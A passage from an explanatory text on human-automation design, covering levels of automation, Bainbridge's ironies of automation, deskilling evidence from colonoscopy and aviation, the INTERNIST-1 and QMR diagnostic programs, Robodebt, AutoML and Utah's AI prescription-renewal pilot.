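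The designer then works out what each kind of help requires. Suppose the bank wants the software to judge the income, with the clerk as a check. The clerk must be able to see that the software has treated a hotel worker's earnings as unstable, know in time to intervene that it is about to refuse on that ground, and correct the judgement and have the software recalculate. Johnson and his co-authors call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. A bank that had specified only "level 5" could have built an approve button without meeting any of these requirements.

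The row also shows that the bank has two workable arrangements. It can switch between them if the software goes down or the clerk is overloaded, provided that someone has built the support for both.

The method takes a lot of work, since a real loan desk might need a hundred rows. The ratings are also the designer's own judgements, so a designer who wrongly believes that the software can recognise seasonal work will fill in that row wrongly. The method doesn't predict how much better people will perform, either. Johnson and colleagues used it to design the controls of a humanoid robot whose team came second in the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. This shows that the method is practical for a demanding system, though a strong team might have done well with another method. For someone about to build an interface,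 a list of what the clerk must be able to see and change is still more useful than a number.

### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected that a single scale from human control to full automation implies that more of one means less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he replaced it with separate axes for human control and automation, so that a design can be high or low on each. He thought designers should usually aim for high levels of both. He also noted that Sheridan had been surprised by how seriously people took the original levels.

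Shneiderman illustrates the four combinations with devices that give pain relief to patients in hospital.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose and prevents an overdose |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | Software chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

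A single scale of automation would put a drip and a fully automatic pump at opposite ends, even though the patient controls neither. Separate axes for automation and human control show this similarity. They also cover activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves rather than automate.

A phone camera is one of his best examples of a design that is high on both. The software sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. The user chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, and sees on the screen roughly what the picture will look like. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user taps the friend's face. Most people get closer to the picture they wanted this way than they would by adjusting every setting on an old manual camera.

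Shneiderman's claim holds for the camera, but for reasons that don't apply everywhere. The user and the software mostly decide different things. Where their decisions overlap, as with focus, the user can see a mistake before taking the picture and makes the final decision, and a blurred photo does little harm. "Control" here means being able to override the software, since the user does very little of the adjusting.

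The pain device fits the theory less well, even in the version that Shneiderman recommends. If a patient squeezes the trigger three minutes after the last dose and the software calculates that another would be dangerous, it can protect the patient only by withholding the dose. The device can explain the limit, as he proposes, and the patient still controls the timing of doses within it, but the patient has no control over this dose. A designer who wants the protection has to accept that loss of control, and most people would accept it in this case.

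High automation and human control sometimes conflict because a person can't decide fast enough. An airbag, for example, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers under high automation and low human control.

He treats the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, as a case of excessive automation. Its flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Boeing could have avoided much of this loss of control without automating any less, by describing the system and training pilots to override it. An airbag is different because no manual could enable a driver to decide when to deploy it.

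Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and automation as future research. Until those measures exist, two designers can disagree about where a product belongs on his chart, much as the experts' judgments of the nuclear scenarios differed from the technical records. The designers can resolve more of their disagreement by picking one decision, such as the next dose, and asking whether the patient's choice or the software's takes effect when the two differ.

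## Monitoring a system that usually works

An operator who has a computer-controlled arm unscrew a nut on the seabed still has work to do. Sheridan divided supervisory control into five tasks: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The operator plans which nut to remove and what to do if it sticks. She instructs the computer by recording the movement and setting the resistance at which it should stop. While the arm turns, she monitors the camera picture and force readings, and if the tool slips, she intervenes by stopping the arm or steering it by hand. Afterwards, she may learn that corroded nuts need shorter turns and change her instructions for the next one.

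She is in the loop for the plan, which she must approve, and on the loop for each turn, which she monitors and can override. Most of the trouble comes from monitoring and intervening. When a system works well, the operator may see no problems for weeks and then have to act quickly on one that the machine could not handle.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, explains why people are badly placed to monitor a system that usually works. Its argument rests partly on experiments and partly on reasoning.

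Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operators keep whatever he cannot work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge offered no data for this description of how engineers commonly worked.

Operators who only monitor a system stop practising how to control it. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. She inferred that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. But the studies compared experts with beginners, so they showed the benefit of practice without measuring how fast people lose skill when they stop. She simply stated as fact that physical skills fade without use.

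Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and when they are not running the plant, they have no up-to-date picture of what it is about to do. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do so.

The step about attention had the best experimental support in 1983. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's studies, published in 1950, that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. (People who approve one action after another for an AI agent instead get tired from too many requests.) Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them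 in. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

Monitoring also poses a logical problem. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she cannot check those decisions by making them herself. She can only judge whether they look acceptable.

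Finally, the machine usually hands over control when something unusual has happened, so operators need more skill than on an ordinary day, even though lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge deduced this and cited no direct test of it. She also expected the problem to get worse over time, because the first supervisors had once run their plants by hand, but their successors would never have learned to. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

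### Taking over after a failure

Psychologists later tested the last step, which they called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. People who have been watching an automated system are slower to notice a fault, or worse at taking over, than people who have been doing the work. "Out of the loop" describes the person's state, as in Merat and colleagues' definitions for drivers.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave participants a car-navigation task with a simulated expert system, at several levels of automation from none to full. When the expert system failed, participants who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions by themselves. They still knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less well what those facts meant. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness of the situation. Workload had not differed between the levels, and there was no distracting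 second task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passive processing, in which people receive a decision without having to work anything out.

The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a skill, so it separates the effect of losing track of the situation from the effect of losing practice. However, automation does not consistently reduce awareness. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to be better at the more automated settings, but people still recovered badly from failures if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them.

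In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in the analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying on students. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and again by how well people performed, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The result ranges from −1, when more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, when it always goes with better performance.

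The average was +0.51 across 16 experiments while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Five of the nine showed a decline, three showed essentially no relationship and one showed a slight improvement. These figures describe how consistent the direction was, not how much worse people did, so a one-second delay could count as much as a crash.

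The pattern was stronger, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments comparing machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose the action. Onnasch and colleagues recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that they can take over. At the loan desk, that would favour software that estimates the risk and leaves the decision to the clerk. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 average is weak support for a general rule.

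### What happens to skills over months and years

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show whether people lose a skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about physical skill and more accurate about knowledge.

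The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of doctors' work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the software was on only some days, and the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

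The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but other things had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations of all kinds rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the extra workload might explain the drop. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

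Another result should make readers cautious. In the months after the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did with it, compared with 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction. If the only change had been that doctors did worse with the software off, the rate with it on should have been at least as high as before. The difference could be due to chance. Otherwise, either the doctors had become less careful both with and without the software, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

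Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. That would be dependence, which might wear off once the software was gone, whereas a lost skill would take retraining to recover.

To see what happens when the software is taken away, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

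| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI had gone |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI had gone |

Neither Norwegian group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggested that any loss may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial can't rule out a small loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

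*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison with the Polish study, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Detection without AI did not decline over three years at one centre, but doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues wrote that studies of the question differ too much for a definite conclusion. On present evidence, a temporary dependence is more plausible than a lasting loss of skill, though the Polish result may reflect neither.

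Longer exposure to automation may have a larger effect. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Lenharo also reports a trial that bears on Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, a skill needed to supervise AI-written code. A quiz straight after one task is weak evidence about a whole career, but engineers who rely on AI while learning may never acquire the skills they need to check its work.

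### Keeping people prepared

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach them how the plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

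In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested the effect of a brief return to manual work. Participants in a flight simulation did two tasks by hand while monitoring an automated engine display, and for the first 40 minutes they missed many of its failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once it was automated again. A short period of manual work seems to revive attention within a session, but the researchers did not test whether it preserves a skill over years.

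This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of tasks changes during the work. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected costs to designers who fix the type and level of automation in advance. Adaptive systems can have two aims, relieving overloaded operators and giving idle ones something to do. A system that takes over whenever work gets difficult leaves the operator practising only the easy cases, which prepares her poorly for a failure. Handing work back for practice may make the system perform worse in the meantime, and the operator needs time to switch from watching to controlling. In either case, she has to know which tasks the computer is handling, or some may go undone.

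A designer can avoid these switches by leaving part of the task with the person permanently. In an experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. With this split, participants responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation and tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand.

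Training can also include failures of the machine itself. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people a decision aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, which reduced the risk of automation bias but did not remove it. Bainbridge advised against creating extra failures during real work, because operators would stop trusting the system.

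None of these experiments followed professionals through years of AI use. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was no established solution to the loss of skills.

### When a skill can safely go

People have given up many skills without harm, and keeping one takes time they could spend on something else. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade remembers worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening it.

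Chehade's example is one surgeon's recollection, but it shows what makes losing an old skill safe. Keyhole surgery still had complications, but surgeons acquired another way to deal with them. Until they did, patients still needed someone who could operate the old way. Whether it is safe to lose a skill therefore depends not only on how reliable the machine is, but also on what happens when it fails and whether anyone needs the old skill to notice the failure.

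In Bainbridge's view, operators don't need to keep the skill of stabilising a process by hand if it can shut itself down simply and cheaply, because nobody has to take over. A plane in the air can't shut down this way. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought even a skilled operator would be too slow, so the response had to be automatic. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

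Suppose the bank spends £2,000 a year having the loan clerk assess some applications without the software, to stay in practice. The software goes down twice a year, and each outage delays applications by a day, at a cost of £100. Outages alone don't justify the practice, because they cost only £200 a year. But suppose that once every five years the software also starts misjudging a whole group of applicants without any sign of a fault, and that catching this early would save £50,000. Catching it early every time would save an average of £10,000 a year, so the practice pays for itself if it raises the clerk's chance of noticing by 20 percentage points. If the fault occurs only once in fifty years, even a clerk who always noticed it would save just £1,000 a year, and the bank could reasonably let the clerk's skill lapse.

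It makes sense to let a skill lapse when the harm people would prevent by keeping it, averaged over time, is smaller than the cost of keeping it. A few specialists may be enough to preserve the skill if they can arrive in time, as they could at a bank but not in a cockpit. The frequency of silent faults is hard to estimate, because a bank whose software has never had one can't tell from its records whether to expect the first in five years or in fifty.

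## From automated verdicts to interactive decision support

People lose practice and attention when a machine does the work and they only monitor it. Designers can avoid part of this problem by building machines that help people make decisions but leave the decisions to them. Makers of medical software turned to this kind of decision support in the mid-1980s, after about ten years' work on a program designed to diagnose on its own.

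### A program for the whole of internal medicine

In the early 1970s Jack Myers, a physician whom other leading American clinicians consulted about their hardest cases, began writing a diagnostic program with Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that their first version reasoned from the causes of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, so they dropped it after a year. Randolph Miller, then a medical student who could program, joined them in 1973 and helped build its simpler replacement, INTERNIST-1.

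The new version relied on lists. By 1982 it held profiles of more than 500 diseases and a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, according to Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. A consultation had five steps:

1. The physician typed in the findings that the patient had, and the relevant ones that the patient lacked, in the program's own vocabulary.
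2. The program scored every disease that could explain at least one of the findings.
3. It grouped the leading disease with its competitors. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Otherwise the patient may have both.
4. If the leader had no competitor, or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, the program concluded that the patient had the disease. If not, it usually asked for more findings and scored the diseases again.
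5. It set aside the findings that the diagnosis explained and started again on the rest.

Here is how the program would score alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, for an invented patient:

| Finding | How the program rates it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | The disease is an unusual cause of it | +4 |
| History of chronic alcoholism | The disease accounts for a substantial minority of cases | +10 |
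| Mallory bodies (a sign of cell damage) in a liver sample | The disease is the most common cause | +20 |
| No fever | Most patients with the disease have a fever | −15 |
| A swollen joint that the disease does not explain | Of medium importance | −10 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

The program compared this total with the scores of competing diseases, and would conclude that the patient had alcoholic hepatitis only if all of them scored −81 or lower.

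Miller and his co-authors tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Of the 43 major diagnoses in these cases, the program missed 18, the hospital's own doctors missed 15, and the experts the journal had invited to discuss the cases missed eight. These figures overstate the program's ability, because the team left out any case with a major disease that was not yet in its lists, and only 19 of 42 cases qualified. The program also could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. Miller and his colleagues judged it too unreliable for use with patients.

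But INTERNIST-1 correctly made seven diagnoses that the hospital's doctors or the invited expert had missed. A physician might therefore have learned something from it even though it was less accurate overall. The trouble was that this typically took 60 to 90 minutes, because she had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and watch while the program slowly worked through it.

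### The Greek Oracle

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the poor uptake of diagnostic programs partly on their developers' ambitious idea of what a program should do. Shortliffe spelled out this "Greek Oracle" model a year later in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*. In this model, a physician asks the program for advice and answers its questions about the patient, but the program directs the conversation and produces the recommendation.

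Miller and Masarie objected that the model wasted physicians' special skill at observing patients and gave them too little control over how they used the program's knowledge. A doctor who was fairly sure that her patient had lupus might only want to know whether lupus would explain one odd blood result, but with INTERNIST-1 she had to enter the whole case and follow the program's line of questioning. Miller added that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so few need a machine to take over the whole case.

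The physician was always in the loop because she could ignore the program's diagnosis, but she had no say in how the program reached it.

### Quick Medical Reference

In 1984 and 1985 Miller, Myers and Fred Masarie, a physician who had left surgical training, turned INTERNIST-1 into a set of tools called Quick Medical Reference, or QMR. It used the same store of medical knowledge, but the physician chose what to ask and usually had an answer within seconds or a few minutes. It offered help at three levels:

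| Level | What the physician might ask | What QMR did |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic textbook | Which diseases predispose someone to a heart attack? | Looked up and sorted entries |
| Intermediate consultant | What could explain a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count? | Combined entries and listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top |
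| Full consultant | What is wrong with this patient? | Worked through the case much as INTERNIST-1 had |

QMR could also criticise a physician's proposed diagnosis. It listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the findings she should have expected but had not seen, and unchecked findings that would help confirm it. In the lecture *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller (2002) called the physician the system's "pilot". He wanted researchers to test the person and the program together instead of testing the program alone on cases.

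The new design had practical as well as philosophical reasons. QMR ran on a personal computer, whereas INTERNIST-1 users needed an account on a research machine at Stanford. Pople had meanwhile tried to build a better oracle that would represent how an illness develops over time and where in the body it is. Myers gave up supplying its knowledge. He had already spent ten years on the existing lists and said he did not have another hundred years left. QMR kept those lists and relied on the physician to judge timing and anatomy, so it was also a way to make a flawed program useful with little extra work.

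In 1999 Charles Friedman and colleagues published a test of QMR and a rival program, Iliad, on 216 physicians and medical students. Consulting a program helped a little, raising the share of cases in which they listed the correct diagnosis from 39.5 per cent to 45.4 per cent.

A company began to sell QMR in 1990, but sales eventually faltered and it is no longer on the market. Miller suspected that buyers had too little training, since even very capable physicians could not use the program well after an hour's lecture. An equally likely reason is that physicians have to realise they need help before they consult an interactive tool, and those who are confident in a wrong diagnosis see no need. Reminders avoid this problem because they appear without the physician having to ask. In a 1976 experiment that Miller cites, nine physicians acted on 51 per cent of events that called for a response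 when a computer prompted them, and on 22 per cent when it did not.

### Four kinds of support

*Decision support* covers systems that leave the person very different amounts of thinking to do. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists six functions in medicine: alerting, interpreting, critiquing, assisting, diagnosing and managing. For a designer, it is often more useful to ask what is left for the person to do. At the loan desk, the software could help in four ways:

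| Kind of support | What the software does | What the clerk still does | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds the applicant's earlier loans and repayments | All of the judging | She doesn't think to ask for the record that matters |
| Recommend | Suggests a refusal | Accepts the suggestion or decides otherwise | She accepts it without looking at the case |
| Criticise | Points out, after she proposes a loan, that the applicant's contract ends in September | Decides first, then reconsiders | She defends her first idea |
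| Set out evidence for and against | Lists reasons to lend and reasons to refuse | Weighs them | The choice of reasons steers her |

The computer scientist Tim Miller named the last approach *evaluative AI* in 2023. He argued that people should be able to explore the evidence for several options without first seeing the machine's recommendation.

Designers who set out to build one kind of decision support can easily end up building another. QMR retrieves information when it lists 135 possible diagnoses, but it also recommends one by ranking an infection first. Software that criticises every loan approval but never a refusal is in effect recommending refusal.

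### Do the alternatives work better than a recommendation?

Several AI systems recommend treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but hospitals had adopted none of them when Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried out alternatives to recommendations in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. Doctors treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give or remove and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Guidelines leave much of this uncertain, and a treatment that helps one organ can harm another.

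The team built seven interfaces from a single model. One recommended a treatment, while others showed what was unusual about the patient, the risk of death, how that risk differed between treatment plans, or what earlier clinicians had done for similar patients. Twenty-five physicians in specialist training then worked through four complex cases while thinking aloud, three with different interfaces and one without AI.

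Different kinds of information affected the physicians' reasoning at different points. Some helped them resolve contradictory signs, some led them to consider alternatives, and some made them favour a particular plan. Physicians valued information that was relevant to the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they already knew. The study collected only five or six decisions for each interface on each case, so it can show how information enters physicians' reasoning, but not which interface would save more patients.

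Some doctors already use language models for this kind of support without a special interface. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically worked out their own ideas first and then asked a model what they had missed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three online experiments in which family doctors assessed patients with and without an early list of possible diagnoses. The researchers expected the list to make doctors less certain and more willing to search, but found no clear and consistent effect. Doctors tended to ask for less information and change their minds less often when the list included their own first idea. A list of possibilities can therefore have much the same effect as a recommendation if readers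 look for their own answer in it.

The case for the alternatives therefore rests more on how people reason than on proof of better decisions. A bank that wanted to try them could have clerks judge old applications whose outcome it knows, some with a recommendation and some with the evidence on both sides. (How often people follow a recommendation that they should reject is a subject of its own.)

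### Robodebt: when a clue became a verdict

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money from benefit recipients it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income they had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly earnings in tax records. A mismatch was a good reason to investigate, but it could not prove a debt, because benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight.

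Under the earlier system, compliance officers investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records before calculating a debt. The automated scheme dropped those checks. From 2016 the agency asked recipients to explain the mismatch online, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If someone did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software divided the yearly total evenly between fortnights. A debt notice could then go out without an officer obtaining the missing evidence or checking whether the result made sense.

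Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each one, including those in which she had no work. Assume, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$600 while out of work, but an apparent income of A$1,000 reduces that to A$150. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

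Averaging would have worked for someone with the same pay all year. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme pointed out in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce all debts that relied on averaging to zero. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, reported in July 2023. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the inquiry found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the Social Security Act. *RoboDebt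 Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. LSJ, a law society journal, reports that the social services department repeatedly raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015. The Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading because it did not disclose the plan to use averaging. Tribunals then rejected averaging in many individual cases while the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

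Requiring a person to approve each debt would not have been enough to fix the scheme. BTW Media argues that the decisive defect came before the software. An officer who saw "A$1,000 a fortnight" on a screen and pressed a button would have sent out the same false demands, only more slowly. The earlier officers were useful because they could get the payslips. The automated scheme left that job to the recipient, the person with the least power in the process, and treated a lack of reply as confirmation of the average.

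### Automated machine learning

Software developers made a milder version of the same change in their own work. To build a model that predicts loan defaults, someone has to clean the data, pick a type of model and adjust its settings. *Automated machine learning*, or AutoML, automates these steps with a search program. Auto-WEKA (2013) and auto-sklearn (2015) were early examples. The user supplies the data, a measure of success and a time limit. The program builds many combinations of cleaning steps, models and settings, tests them on held-back data, and returns the one that performs best.

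The model with the best score may still be useless. Suppose the bank's old records include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. A model that uses this column will predict defaults in those records very well, because the bank writes only to people who are already late. But it won't help with new applicants, who haven't been sent any letters yet. The search program would keep the column because it improves the score, whereas anyone who works at the loan desk would know to remove it.

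Users also found it hard to trust a search they could not see into. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) reported in *ATMSeer* that people distrusted the automatic results and so let the search run for as long as they could, which wasted much of the time it was supposed to save. They built a display that let users watch the search, compare the models it had tried and redirect it while it ran. Users could rule out some types of model, narrow the range of a setting or give the search more time.

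For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed users ranging from hobbyists to industry researchers and argued that designers should aim for a partnership instead of full automation. Some users cared most about simplicity. A hobbyist who wants a working model by the evening may be happy to let the program choose, but a researcher who has to defend or reproduce a result needs more control.

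Newer tools may shift the balance again. AI agents can now write and run a series of experiments from a request in plain English. A language model may well infer from the column's name that reminder letters come too late to be useful.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

Designers do not always begin with too much automation and then learn to bring people back, although INTERNIST-1, Robodebt and AutoML could suggest this. An automated verdict can succeed when the question is narrow and the inputs are standard. According to Miller, the only diagnostic programs in widespread use by 2002 were small ones that interpreted heart traces, blood gases or lung tests, and these were much closer to an oracle than to QMR. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images.

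Renewing a prescription looks like such a question, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions at patients' request. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and includes a procedure for escalating cases to physicians, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state can run the pilot because a 2024 programme lets it suspend some of its laws on licensing and professional conduct for such tests.

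The plan reduces doctors' review of renewals in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can handle that category alone. Reviewers then check 10 per cent of cases, and HLTH (2026) describes a last stage with only random audits. At that point, nobody would see most renewals before the patient collected the drug.

The results so far come from the stage with full review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and one or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of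 the company, said that doctors were still in the loop although the AI was "doing all the work". The pilot has therefore tested the AI as an adviser, but not yet without doctors' review.

For every 1,000 requests, these figures imply about 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor approved. If reviewers checked only one case in ten, they would see about two of the 22. Some of the others might be harmless, since a doctor who withholds approval may only be missing a blood test result. Doctors also disagree with each other, and the agreement rates don't show how often they would question a colleague's renewals. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the independent review the state has started is important.

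Even if doctors reviewed 250 renewals at the first stage and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Doctronic's founders expected that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, that rate would mean 240 dangerous ones. According to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), the physicians and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah had a more basic complaint, which was that the pilot had taken them by surprise.

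The founders hope to expand to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. This would be a much larger step, because no doctor would have already diagnosed the patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that, in a study the company released in 2025, its system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99 per cent. The agreement on treatment is reassuring if the clinicians were right. But when the diagnoses differ, someone has to find out which one is wrong, and a patient alone with the software would struggle to do that.

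## Who takes the initiative: tools, assistants and teammates

A doctor has to ask QMR for help, whereas a reminder appears unprompted and may interrupt a doctor whose diagnosis is already right. Designers therefore have to settle who starts each task, as well as who makes the final decision. Two proposals from the early 1960s still influence how they think about this choice.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

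In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day. The commander would formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and get a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle was over. The numbers would give him only a tactic to investigate further.

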